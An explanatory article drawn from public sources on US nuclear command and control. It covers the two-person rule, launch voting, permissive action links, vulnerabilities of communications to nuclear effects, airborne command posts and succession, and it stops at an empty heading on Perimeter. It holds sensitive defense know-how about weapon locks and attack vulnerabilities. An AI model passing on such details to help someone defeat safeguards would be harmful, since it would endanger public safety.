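The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Both must have passed the reliability screening and know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorized step, so a guard who does not understand the work cannot count as the second person.

A U.S. Air Force instruction on the two-person rule lets one of the two people go briefly out of the other's sight if constant observation is unsafe or physically impossible. It also allows exceptions where a weapon's own safety rules provide for them, or where an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon's security. A war-plan exercise does not count as an emergency.

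Launch procedures also divide control of keys and codes between people. The crew of a Titan II, an ICBM that the United States retired in the 1980s, had to turn two keys at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). Crews also work under "split knowledge" arrangements, in which no single person has all the information needed to complete a critical step.

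### Missile crews and their votes

Two officers staff each underground launch control center. After authenticating the EAM, they enter the number of the strike plan into their computer, which assigns the missiles their wartime targets. They use the codes in the message to unlock the missiles and take their launch keys from a safe. At the time given in the order, the officers turn their keys together.

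Each launch crew can send one "vote" to launch. A squadron has 50 missiles and five crews, and its missiles launch once two crews have voted. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of requiring two votes. The middle column assumes that each crew has a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack and receiving the order. The last column assumes that each crew has a one-in-10,000 chance of voting when it should not, and that the crews' errors are independent.

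| Votes required | Chance that enough crews can carry out a real order | Chance of enough mistaken votes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97 percent | 1 in 2,000 |
| Two | 81 percent | 1 in 10 million |
| Three | 50 percent | 1 in 100 billion |

Requiring two votes instead of one gives up some positive control but makes a mistaken launch thousands of times less likely. Requiring a third would give up much more control to reduce a risk that is already small. The calculation leaves out the unlock codes, which crews do not have until an EAM arrives. It also assumes that crews make errors independently, which is not true if they all receive the same mistaken order. Voting therefore protects against a fault or a bad decision at one launch center but does very little about an error higher in the chain of command.

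The same arrangement limits a crew's ability to stop a launch by refusing the order. Knight-Boyle points out that six of a squadron's ten launch officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch.

### Aboard a submarine

A submarine on patrol has no neighboring crew to cast a second vote, so its own crew must carry out the checks. The captain and the executive officer, who is second in command, open a safe to get the key needed for firing. Knight-Boyle reports that a launch takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer.

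The Department of Defense states that submarine crews, like ICBM crews, cannot launch without an authorization code that arrives by emergency action message (EAM). Until the late 1990s, a submarine's officers could physically have launched without an external code, and the Navy relied on procedure and the number of people involved to prevent an unauthorized launch. The argument for this arrangement was that a submarine might lose contact with the shore during a war. Requiring a code strengthened negative control (the prevention of unauthorized use), but it also made retaliation depend on someone surviving to send the code.

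A submarine crew takes longer to prepare to fire than an ICBM crew, which needs about two minutes. The submarine crew has to bring the boat to launch depth and hold it steady while they ready the missiles, and the first missile is ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives. The submarine then fires one missile every 15 seconds, so it could launch 20 in just under five minutes.

### Bombers and the go order

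Bomber crews can take off without permission to attack. In the late 1950s Strategic Air Command adopted a procedure, widely known as "fail-safe", in which bombers sent up on warning flew to a set point outside enemy territory. Unless they received a coded order to go on, they turned back there without needing a recall message.

This default makes a communications failure much less dangerous, because a bomber whose radio breaks before the go order arrives does not attack. But the bomber would also turn back if the president sent the order and it did not get through.

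A bomber crew receives a go order as an emergency action message (EAM), which it authenticates with its own sealed codes. To use the aircraft's nuclear bombs or cruise missiles, the crew also needs an external code for the pre-arming circuit. In Blair's timeline, bombers based in the United States begin dropping bombs or firing cruise missiles eight to 12 hours after the Russian launch.

### Permissive action links and the other codes

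The phrase "nuclear codes" covers several codes with different jobs.

| Code | What it has to match | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| President's identity code | The command center's record | Confirms who is giving the order |
| Authentication code in the EAM | The crew's sealed authenticator | Shows that the message is genuine |
| Launch or enabling code | A lock in the missile or aircraft system | Lets the crew launch the missile or begin arming the weapon |
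| Permissive action link code | A lock in or attached to the weapon | Allows arming |

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. The official definition is broad enough to include equipment outside the weapon, so writers sometimes use the term for all such locks, wherever they are. The Department of Defense's manual, however, describes PALs as a feature of the warhead and lists two other locks as features of the wider weapon system. The "code enable system" controls bombs and cruise missiles aboard strategic bombers, and the "positive enable system" blocks the launch of an ICBM until the crew enters a code.

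A launch code protects a warhead only while it is on a missile that needs the code, so a bomb in a storage vault needs a lock on the weapon itself. President Kennedy ordered these locks, called permissive action links (PALs), for US nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because many of the weapons were at allied bases.

The department does not install every control feature on every weapon, and its handbook does not list which weapons have PALs. The B61 bombs in Europe have them, and so generally do the bombs and cruise missiles carried by US strategic bombers. Most outside specialists believe the warheads on ICBMs and submarine missiles lack them. Those warheads are normally inside silos or submarines, where the launch system requires its own code.

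Bombs for allied aircraft also stay with an American unit until a nuclear control order arrives through both the NATO and the US channels. The American unit then hands each bomb to the allied unit that will deliver it. Permission to transfer the weapon and permission to use it normally arrive together.

Modern US warheads have two independent electrical locks, called stronglinks, in addition to the PAL, so entering a PAL code is not enough to make a weapon explode. One stronglink opens only for a signal pattern that a person has to enter, because the weapon cannot store it. The other opens when sensors register the motion expected on the way to a target, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. Stronglinks mainly prevent accidents, while PALs are meant to stop unauthorized people. The design standard requires that, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance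 of a premature nuclear explosion in normal conditions be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime.

### Which forces the president can still stop

No one can recall or disarm an ICBM or a submarine missile after launch. Test missiles carry explosives that safety officers can use to destroy them if they go off course, but missiles on alert do not. Opponents of adding such a device argue that it could fail, or that an enemy could try to use it.

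The president has very little time to cancel an ICBM launch. In Blair's timeline, the Pentagon center finishes sending the order 18 to 20 minutes after the Russian launch, and the first US missiles leave at 22 minutes. If writing and sending a cancellation took one minute, the president would have one to three minutes to decide. An order that set a later launch time would allow longer, but Russian warheads might destroy the silos first.

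Submarines start firing at 35 to 40 minutes, which leaves at least 15 minutes to cancel the launch order after it goes out. In principle, a stop order that arrived partway through a salvo could also prevent the launch of the missiles still on board. In practice, the limit may be whether the message reaches a submerged submarine in time.

A bomber can turn back until its crew releases a weapon, which may be hours after the go order. Once the crew has that order, they no longer treat silence as a signal to return, so recalling them requires a message. Harvey gives this as one reason for having two-way links with bombers; another is to learn from the crew what a strike has damaged. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, General Stephen Davis (2026), who commands the Air Force's bombers and ICBMs, describes bombers carrying the new Long Range Standoff cruise missile as "recallable/re-targetable".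 The missile is due in service in 2030. His description applies to the aircraft with the missile still on board and does not mean that crews could recall a missile in flight.

To end a nuclear war, the president would have to reach every unit that still had weapons, including any held in reserve, rather than just cancel one order. Although two votes are enough to launch a squadron's missiles, a ceasefire could fail if a single submarine or bomber did not receive the message.

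## Communications built to survive a nuclear attack

To reach every crew, an order to fire or to stop must travel over cables and radio links, some of which would have to work while nuclear weapons were exploding. The Department of Defense divides these links into two layers. The everyday network, or "thick line", keeps the president in secure and continuous contact with the government and the forces in peacetime and in a crisis. The "thin line" is a smaller set of links that should keep working during and after an attack. It connects the president with the defense secretary, the Joint Chiefs chairman and the main commanders, and carries warning data from the sensors and status reports from the forces.

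*Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (Guerrero, 2019) lists four kinds of link in the thin line: a wired message network, ultra-high-frequency (UHF) radio between stations in sight of each other, extremely-high-frequency (EHF) satellite links, and a one-way broadcast at very low and low frequencies (VLF and LF). The variety is useful because nuclear explosions affect each kind of link differently. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, then in charge of nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2024 that the Air Force could not simply mass-produce one radio for everybody, because messages have to get through in different ways.

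### What nuclear explosions do to a link

Blast and heat destroy antennas, cables and switching stations near the explosion. Large antennas are especially hard to protect. A Cold War low-frequency system had masts 373 meters tall at Silver Creek in Nebraska and Hawes in California. According to Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2025), engineers rated them to withstand a "moderate" nuclear blast within ten miles, but they would have had little protection against a weapon aimed at the site.

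A nuclear explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP). If the weapon explodes above the atmosphere, its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules about 20 to 40 kilometers up. The Earth's magnetic field deflects these electrons, causing them to radiate a pulse that peaks within billionths of a second. Antennas and long wires pick up the pulse and carry a surge into connected electronics.

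The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion can reach anything within line of sight. An explosion 400 kilometers up can be seen from about 2,200 kilometers away, so one weapon above the middle of the contiguous United States could affect nearly all of it. In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon at that height over the Pacific in the Starfish Prime test. The pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away, and radiation left in space by the explosion damaged several satellites. Engineers protect equipment with metal enclosures and devices that divert surges. They can test a single shelter with a simulated pulse, but nobody has tested a whole continental network against the pulse from an actual nuclear explosion.

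Nuclear explosions can also block radio signals without damaging equipment. The ionosphere, a layer of air that begins about 60 kilometers up, contains many free electrons, and radiation from a nuclear explosion frees many more. In the lower ionosphere, a passing radio wave sets these electrons moving, and their collisions with air molecules turn the wave's energy into heat. At high frequencies and above, the loss in decibels is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. Each 10 decibels of loss cuts the power by a factor of ten, so if explosions added a loss of 90 decibels at 10 megahertz, only a billionth of the power would get through. Under the same conditions, the added loss would be about 22 decibels at 20 megahertz and 0.1 decibels at 300 megahertz.

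Scintillation can still disrupt signals at higher frequencies. Explosions leave the electrons in uneven patches, which delay parts of a wave by different amounts. The parts arrive out of step and partly cancel, so the signal fades in and out. Scintillation can interrupt a satellite link even where absorption is negligible, but like absorption, it weakens as the frequency rises.

The effects in the table are the ones Guerrero gives, mostly from records of US atmospheric tests.

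| Band | Frequency | Use in nuclear command | Effect of nuclear explosions on the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely low (ELF) | 76 hertz in the former US system | Alerting submerged submarines, until 2004 | None observed |
| Very low and low (VLF, LF) | 3 to 300 kilohertz | One-way orders to the forces | None observed on waves that follow the ground |
| High (HF) | 3 to 30 megahertz | Long-range backup | Blackouts from minutes to hours or days |
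| Very high and ultra high (VHF, UHF) | 30 megahertz to 3 gigahertz | Aircraft, and some satellites | Blackouts from minutes to hours or days |
| Super high (SHF) | 3 to 30 gigahertz | High-capacity satellites | Blackouts from scintillation |
| Extremely high (EHF) | 30 to 300 gigahertz | Protected satellites | Blackouts of a few minutes |

### Landlines and high-frequency radio

Cables can carry far more data than the radio links in the thin line, work in both directions, and are hard to jam. The wired network for nuclear messages is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), which used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Guerrero compares its lines to those of a commercial long-distance company, with copper wire near the users and optical fiber where many lines meet. Glass fiber does not pick up an electromagnetic pulse, but the electronics that switch and amplify the signals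 can pick one up, and those electronics need electricity.

An enemy can locate the fixed switching centers in peacetime. If all the sites connect through one hub, losing it cuts off everyone. In a ring, messages can travel the other way around after one break, but a second break splits the network in two. Guerrero calls the survivability of a wired network "highly questionable". In a 2024 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Paul Bracken recalls that the Air Force seriously feared nuclear attacks on the Bell telephone network and the power grid during the Cold War. The wired network is therefore most valuable for launch under attack, when orders would go out before most of the warheads landed, and would be unreliable after riding out an attack.

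The ionosphere bends high-frequency radio waves back to the ground, so a modest transmitter can reach across an ocean without cables or satellites. The Air Force broadcasts coded messages this way every day, and hobbyists with shortwave receivers record them.

But the method depends on the part of the atmosphere that nuclear explosions disturb most. Carter (1985) explains in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* that extra electrons in the lower ionosphere would absorb the signal before it could bend back to Earth. Operators can reduce the absorption by raising the frequency, but if they raise it too far, the signal passes through the ionosphere into space. High-frequency radio might therefore be useless in the first hours of a nuclear war but valuable again a day later.

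Line-of-sight UHF radio avoids the ionosphere, but its range is short. An aircraft ten kilometers up can reach ground stations at most about 360 kilometers away, so a message crossing the country needs several relay aircraft. A rocket can get much higher, and from the 1960s until 1991 the United States kept some ICBMs that carried a transmitter in place of a warhead. According to Cortino and Murphy, the transmitters would have broadcast launch codes if leaders had no other way to send them.

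### How deep radio reaches in seawater

Seawater conducts electricity. A radio wave entering it drives electric currents, which use up the wave's energy. The distance over which the wave's strength falls to 37 percent, called the skin depth, is

δ = 1/√(πfμσ).

Here f is the frequency in hertz, μ is the magnetic permeability of water (4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per meter) and σ is the water's conductivity, about 4 siemens per meter. The skin depth is about 1.8 meters at 20 kilohertz, a typical VLF frequency, and 29 meters at 76 hertz. At 10 megahertz, in the HF band, it is eight centimeters. Because of the square root, doubling the skin depth requires cutting the frequency to a quarter.

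Each skin depth costs another 8.7 decibels, which leaves about 13 percent of the power. The losses build up quickly:

| Depth | Loss at 20 kilohertz | Loss at 76 hertz |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 meters | 8.7 decibels | 0.5 decibels |
| 10 meters | 49 decibels | 3 decibels |
| 29 meters | 141 decibels | 8.7 decibels |
| 100 meters | 488 decibels | 30 decibels |

Ten meters below the sea surface, a VLF signal has less than one part in 70,000 of its original power, while an ELF signal still has half. At 100 meters, no receiver could detect the VLF signal.

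According to Carter, a submarine's crew can trail a long receiving wire a few meters or less below the surface while the submarine runs deeper. Keeping the wire near the surface still limits the submarine's depth and speed.

The Navy built ELF transmitters in Wisconsin and Michigan so that submarines could receive messages with their antennas deeper underwater, and shut them down in 2004. Blue-green light also passes through seawater, and Carter mentions proposals to use it for signaling.

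Efficient transmission at low frequencies needs an antenna about as large as the wavelength, which is 15 kilometers at 20 kilohertz and 3,900 kilometers at 76 hertz. No one can build a mast that tall, so engineers use a much smaller, less efficient antenna and feed it a great deal of power. The Navy's ELF stations used many kilometers of cable on poles and sent current through the bedrock beneath. The VLF stations ashore are also large and easy to find, and Carter expected an enemy to destroy them at the start of a nuclear war. Relay aircraft trailing wires several miles long would then take over the broadcast.

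VLF waves travel very far because the ground and the ionosphere guide them around the curve of the Earth. Nuclear explosions can change the height of the ionosphere's lower boundary, but they don't remove it.

### Why low-frequency messages are short

A transmitter sends information by varying a radio wave. Faster changes spread the signal over a wider range of frequencies, so a link limited to a narrow range has to send slowly. An antenna much smaller than the wavelength it transmits works well only in a narrow range around one frequency. Carter's rule of thumb is that the bits sent per second are usually limited to a fraction of the frequency in hertz. Lightning around the world also produces strong VLF noise, so a receiver needs more time on each bit to distinguish a weak signal from the noise.

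Knight-Boyle gives the length of an order as about 150 characters, which is 750 bits at five bits per character. The satellite speeds below are the requirements Guerrero reports for normal and stressed conditions. The VLF speed is a round number typical of old teleprinters, and the ELF speed is based on Carter's estimate of a few bits per minute.

| Link | Speed | Time to send one copy |
|---|---|---|
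| Protected satellite, normal conditions | 19,200 bits per second | 0.04 seconds |
| Protected satellite, stressed conditions | 75 bits per second | 10 seconds |
| VLF broadcast | 50 bits per second | 15 seconds |
| ELF broadcast | 5 bits per minute | 2.5 hours |

Real messages take longer because senders add bits for correcting errors and repeat the whole order several times. ELF was far too slow for a full order, so the Navy used it to send a few letters that told a submarine crew to come closer to the surface and receive a longer message by other means.

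Damage that slows the network would also stop leaders from conferring long before it stopped them from sending a launch order. Intelligible digital speech takes roughly 2,400 bits per second. If an attack cut the satellite link to 75 bits per second, officers could still send a launch order within seconds, but the president could not use that link to talk to advisers.

The VLF and LF link to submarines works in only one direction. A submarine cannot carry the large transmitter these frequencies require, and answering by another radio might reveal its position. The command center therefore cannot tell from the broadcast alone whether the submarine has received an order.

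### Protected satellites

EHF satellites make up for some of these limits. They carry voice and data both ways, including warning reports, and nuclear explosions should interrupt their signals only briefly. The current US system is the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) constellation of six satellites in geosynchronous orbit.

The short wavelength allows a narrow beam from a small antenna. A one-degree beam requires a dish about half a meter wide at 44 gigahertz, where AEHF users transmit, and about 70 meters wide at 300 megahertz. An enemy outside the beam has trouble detecting the transmission. The satellite can also narrow its beam to one area, which weakens interference from elsewhere.

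AEHF terminals also change frequency many times a second, in an order that looks random to anyone without the key. Suppose a signal needs 20 kilohertz and can hop anywhere within a range of two gigahertz, which gives it 100,000 possible channels. A jammer who does not know the sequence can spread power over all of them, leaving only 1/100,000 of it in the channel in use. Or the jammer can concentrate on 1,000 channels and spoil about one hop in a hundred, a loss that error-correcting codes can repair. Sending more slowly also helps, because the receiver can collect more energy for each bit. This is one reason a link under attack drops to 75 bits per second.

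The satellites can relay messages to one another without ground stations along the way. An aircraft over Nebraska can send a message to one satellite, which passes it to others until one is in view of a bomber or submarine on the far side of the world. The links between satellites use frequencies near 60 gigahertz. Oxygen in the atmosphere absorbs these waves strongly, so a station on the ground can hardly jam or overhear them.

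The satellites have weaknesses too. Heavy rain weakens their EHF signals, and a submarine has to raise an antenna above the water to use those signals. The satellites are also few in number and their positions are predictable, so an enemy knows where to aim.

### The equipment in late 2026

The Air Force launched the first AEHF satellite in 2010, and the Space Force launched the last in 2020. In February 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told Congress that the constellation was fully deployed and that the command-post terminals from the Family of Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T) program were "nearing fully-fielded status". The Congressional Research Service was still relying on that testimony in January 2026, so it is unclear whether every command post now has a terminal.

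The replacement for AEHF, Evolved Strategic Satcom (ESS), is still years from use. In 2020, Space Systems Command began paying three companies to develop competing prototypes, and in July 2025 it gave Boeing a $2.8 billion contract for the first two satellites, with options for two more. Boeing expects to deliver the first two by 2031, and the Space Force plans to reach initial capability by 2032, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards $2.4B Contract for New Nuclear Command and Control Satellites*. By then, the oldest AEHF satellite will be more than twenty years old. Later ESS satellites should give global coverage and better service in the Arctic, which bombers would cross on their way to Russia.

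The satellites are expected to cost $12 billion in all, excluding terminals. Each military service buys its own terminals, so a satellite could reach orbit before all its users have the equipment to receive its signals. The most recent public news of the program came in July, when *Space Systems Command Official Highlights Project Enigma's Benefits to Strategic SATCOM Advancement* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a shared cloud platform was helping the government and contractors work on ESS.

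The Space Force also wants more satellites. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes General Chance Saltzman, the head of the service, asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400 of them. This is a good argument when the threat is missiles that destroy satellites one at a time, but a weaker one when it is a nuclear explosion in low orbit, which could damage many at once, as Starfish Prime did on a small scale. The Congressional Research Service notes that US officials are worried about Russia developing a nuclear weapon for use in space.

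Age is another problem for SACCS and the other older links. Deptula, LaPlante and Haddick write in *Modernizing U.S. Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that the system had its last major upgrade in the 1980s, that its parts are hard to maintain, and that connecting it to new submarines, missiles and bombers could be risky. Digital replacements should be faster, and software could route messages around broken links, but Hays warns that they also bring new vulnerabilities to cyberattack and electronic interference. Cortino and Murphy add that some of the new internet-like services may not have been tested for every kind of wartime damage.

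### How much would survive

Guerrero cites an admiral's statement that the connection to Trident missile submarines worked more than 99.99 percent of the time over the long term, and that no submarine on alert had ever missed an exercise launch order. But that record comes from peacetime, when the shore transmitters were intact. Hayes argues that STRATCOM's methods for estimating reliability may give commanders false confidence that they could control nuclear operations during an attack.

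Older assessments differed on how bad the damage would be. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1988) called the president's links to missile submarines "few, fragile, and one-way". *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018), a set of slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, summarizes a more reassuring Cold War study. That study counted 2,307 command and communications targets in the United States, plus 1,580 targets among the nuclear forces. Hitting each one twice would have taken 7,774 warheads. The Soviet Union had enough, but the study held that US missiles would have been launched and bombers would be airborne before the attack was complete. It concluded that enough of the network would survive to assure massive retaliation, even if late.

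That conclusion covers only the simplest task, ordering a large prepared strike, for which a few surviving links might be enough. A limited response is harder. Carter points out that leaders would need a clear idea of the damage at home and confidence that their forces would do exactly what they intended. A ceasefire is harder still because it has to reach every armed unit. An attacker might also ignore most of the links and attack the people who use them. Wright and Fetter (2026), in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, estimate that as few as five warheads, or ten to allow for failures, could cover the highest-priority command targets.

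Cortino and Murphy report that experts frequently question whether the links would survive, and cite James Acton's 2024 article in the Journal of Strategic Studies, *The Survivability of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), Acton argued that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten command and communications systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and that this raises the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war.

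AEHF carries both nuclear and conventional military traffic. An enemy might jam it to hinder US troops in a conventional war, and officers in Washington could mistake the jamming for the start of a nuclear attack. Bracken complains that military planners expect to attack enemy communications but do not account for the risk of escalation. Reserving ESS for nuclear traffic would give an enemy less reason to interfere with it in a conventional war, but any interference would then look more alarming.

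Daryl Press argues in the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that an attack can be highly effective even if it only delays command functions. By Blair's estimates, a president who wants to launch ICBMs under attack has about seven minutes to deliberate, so an EHF blackout of a few minutes could use up much of that time. The blackout would matter far less to submarines, whose crews can wait for the signal to return.

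## Command posts and control after the leadership is lost

A surviving radio link is useful only if someone with authority to give an order survives too. To reduce the risk that no one does, the United States uses both buried command posts and aircraft, and its laws set the order of succession if the president dies. Britain's prime minister leaves written orders aboard the country's missile submarines. The Soviet Union built rockets that could broadcast a launch order after its leaders were dead.

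### The fixed posts

The National Military Command Center is in the Pentagon, which was not built to withstand a nuclear attack. Its alternate is Raven Rock, or "Site R", a bunker that the military dug into a Pennsylvania mountain about 100 kilometers from Washington in the early 1950s. STRATCOM's Global Operations Center is underground at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where staff combine missile warnings, is the best known of the hardened sites. Its steel buildings stand on springs behind blast doors that weigh about 25 tons each.

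Burying command posts deep underground protects them less than it did in the 1960s, when missiles often missed by a kilometer or more. Hays writes that Cheyenne Mountain can withstand high blast pressure but that earth-penetrating weapons are a newer problem. The National Research Council estimated in 2005 that exploding a weapon a few meters underground, instead of at the surface, cuts the yield needed to destroy a buried target by a factor of 15 to 25.

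Many of the posts are also clustered around Washington and Colorado Springs. Command posts on trucks would be harder to target, but Hays finds very little public information about them.

### The president's airborne command post

The E-4B is a Boeing 747 that the Air Force converted into a command post for the president, the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It carries up to 111 people and has shielding against electromagnetic pulse. It can fly for 12 hours without refueling and 72 hours with in-flight refueling, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-4 National Airborne Operations Center*. Cenciotti (2026) reports in *Here's How The E-4B Nightwatch Talks To Submarines* that it also has a 15,000-foot trailing wire for sending orders to submarines.

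At least one E-4B is on alert around the clock "at one of many bases", according to the U.S. Air Force's 2024 fact sheet *E-4B*. Shephard Media's *E-4 commemorates 35 years on alert* likewise describes the aircraft as "sitting on continuous alert". A crew on this kind of alert waits on the ground, ready to take off, so neither source supports some writers' claim that an E-4B is always in the air.

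The size of the fleet also makes continuous flight unlikely. The Air Force has four E-4Bs, which also carry the defense secretary abroad. Keeping one airborne all year would take 8,760 flight hours, or 2,190 per aircraft, before allowing for training or long maintenance periods.

The mistake may come from Strategic Air Command's older practice of keeping a different command post, an EC-135 code-named Looking Glass, in the air at all times from February 1961 to July 1990. A crew on the ground needs warning to escape an attack on its base, while a crew already in the air does not. If a submarine's missile took 12 minutes to arrive and satellites needed the first minute to detect it, an E-4B crew on the ground would have at most 11 minutes to get the alarm, start the engines, take off and fly clear. Moving the alert aircraft among many bases helps because an attacker may not know which base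 to hit.

### The three jobs of the E-6B

The Navy's 16 E-6Bs do more of the relaying of nuclear orders. They fly mainly from Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma and send crews to other bases in California, Nebraska and Maryland, according to *E-6B Mercury*, a page from NAVAIR, the Navy's aircraft procurement command. Neither that page nor Tinker's fact sheet, *E-6B Mercury Airborne Command Post*, gives the number of E-6Bs in the air or on alert at a given time.

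**The submarine relay** is called TACAMO, for "Take Charge and Move Out". The crew receives an Emergency Action Message by satellite or radio and reels out a wire about five miles long. The pilot then flies in a tight circle so that much of the wire hangs steeply, and the crew transmits the message at very low frequency to submerged submarines. The wire is about half a wavelength long, which is enough to transmit efficiently.

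**The airborne command post** is the present form of Looking Glass. The name refers to how it "mirrors" STRATCOM's ground center, according to Military Wiki's *Boeing E-6 Mercury*. A general or admiral commands it with a battle staff of about 20. Hays writes that this officer can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures if the ground centers stop working.

**The airborne launch control system** lets officers on an aircraft launch Minuteman III missiles by radio if the underground crews cannot. Former missile officers describe a timer at each silo that blocks commands from the air while the underground crews are in contact with it. If contact stops for long enough, the silo accepts a coded radio command from the aircraft. An attacker who destroyed every launch control center would still have to destroy the silos.

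Line-of-sight radio from an aircraft reaches at most 360 kilometers, which restricts this job. The bases that control the three missile fields, in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, are roughly 740 to 870 kilometers apart, and the point equally distant from all three is about 475 kilometers from each. To reach all three fields, a single aircraft would have to fly from one to another, or more than one aircraft would have to be in the air.

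### Replacing the aircraft

The E-4B and E-6B are both old designs, and the Pentagon is dividing their work among three programs.

| Aircraft | Work | Number | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-4B | National command post | 4 | In service |
| E-6B | Submarine relay, STRATCOM command post, ICBM launch | 16 | In service; upgrades to extend its life to fiscal 2038 |
| E-4C | Successor to the E-4B | 5 bought | In development |
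| E-130J | Submarine relay only | 31 planned | First airframe delivered, without its mission equipment |
| Looking Glass-Next | STRATCOM command post, ICBM launch | Undecided | Early planning |

The Air Force gave the E-4C contract to Sierra Nevada Corporation in April 2024. Gebara (2026), in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, reports that the company has since acquired five aircraft, four of them for operational use, and is working on equipping them. The aircraft are 747-8s, the last model of the 747.

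The Navy's E-130J is a modified C-130J-30, a propeller-driven transport. The Navy accepted the first aircraft on 15 October 2026, and the contractor Northrop Grumman will now install the communications equipment (Seapower Magazine's *Navy accepts first C-130J-30 for next-generation TACAMO fleet* (2026)). The Navy plans a fleet of 31 (Aviation Week's *New Report Details E-130J Tacamo Fleet Size, Costs*), nearly double the present one.

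GAO has questioned the choice of the C-130. *Navy's New 'Doomsday Plane' Delayed* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that GAO found contractors are having to make existing equipment lighter to fit the smaller airframe. The decision to begin production has slipped by about a year, to April 2029. The program office told GAO that the program was still on track but provided no documents to support this. A C-130 also flies lower and more slowly than the E-6B, but it can use many more airfields, including rough ones, so an enemy would have more places to watch and attack.

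The E-130J will not take over the E-6B's command post or missile-launch roles. The Air Force held an industry day for Looking Glass-Next in December 2025, and Congress has withheld some Air Force money until it receives a plan for the mission, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Air Force could add missile-launch equipment to the E-4C, whose predecessor, the E-4B, cannot launch Minuteman missiles. This would avoid buying another type of aircraft but make the loss of an E-4C more serious. If the Air Force has no replacement when the E-6B retires, it will lose its ability to send launch commands to ICBMs from the air.

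### Four ways to keep control

Command posts give survivors a place to work but don't determine who may order retaliation. Governments have addressed that question in four ways, which differ mainly in who decides and when.

| Arrangement | Who decides on retaliation | When |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | The next person in the legal line | After the attack |
| Pre-delegation | A subordinate commander | After the attack, within limits the leader set earlier |
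| Orders written in advance | The leader | Before the attack |
| A system with preset launch conditions | The leaders who set and activate it, and the duty crew if it has one | Largely before the attack |

### Finding the successor

Succession keeps the decision with a civilian who is legally entitled to make it. In the United States, the vice president comes first, followed by the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the 15 cabinet secretaries. Staff must find out who is dead, reach the highest-ranking survivor and confirm that person's identity. One cabinet member stays away from events such as the State of the Union address, where most of the others gather.

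A president who is alive but out of contact is a harder case. The law lets a successor act if both the president and the vice president are unable to serve, but it does not specify who decides whether they are. A successor could give an order while the president was trying to give a different one over another link.

Under President Carter, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, ran unannounced evacuation exercises, which Hays says clearly exposed weaknesses. In *Rise of the Vulcans* (2004), James Mann describes later exercises under the Reagan administration, in which three teams left Washington for different places, each with a cabinet member prepared to act as president. If each team independently had an even chance of surviving, there was an 88 percent chance that at least one would survive. But Mann reports that the plan could have bypassed the legal order of succession,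 which would have given officers a reason to doubt the new president's authority.

### The declassified record of US pre-delegation

Documents published by the National Security Archive since 1998 show that President Eisenhower authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. In 1956 he approved their use in air defense, so that commanders could fire at attacking bombers without waiting for him. In May 1957 he approved a wider authorization, and detailed instructions followed in 1959. Certain senior commanders could use nuclear weapons if the urgency of the situation "clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor.

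In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a substantial Soviet attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. The arrangement that allowed this continued under Kennedy and President Johnson.

Notes from a White House meeting in October 1968 show that advance instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. For years, these instructions could have led to nuclear strikes on a country that had not attacked. President Johnson approved changes that allowed a more limited response and ruled out answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

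Much less is public about the period after 1968. The powers that Hays attributes to the officer in charge of Looking Glass could be a form of pre-delegation, or they could only allow the officer to pass on an order from a surviving president or successor. The official requirement for the president's explicit authorization supports the second reading, but the procedures are secret. Even an officer with the authority to act without the president would need the codes that unlock the weapons.

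### Britain's letters of last resort

A new British prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

The historian Peter Hennessy, who interviewed officials and former prime ministers, reports that the choices include retaliating, not retaliating, letting the commander decide, and putting the submarine under an ally's command. A prime minister who lets the commander decide has in effect pre-delegated the decision. Under the other options, the commander carries out a decision that the prime minister made in peacetime, possibly years earlier, without knowing who would attack or why.

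The commander must also be sure that the government is gone. Hennessy describes a series of checks for signs of life at home, reportedly including whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. If the submarine's receiver were broken, the crew could wrongly conclude that the country had been destroyed. They would therefore need to check several channels, probably for a long time, but like US submarine crews, they have time to wait.

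The letters work because British crews can fire without a code from shore. A US submarine crew needs such a code, so a letter from the president would be useless unless the code was in the safe with it. Keeping the code there would remove the protection the United States added in the 1990s.

### How Perimeter works

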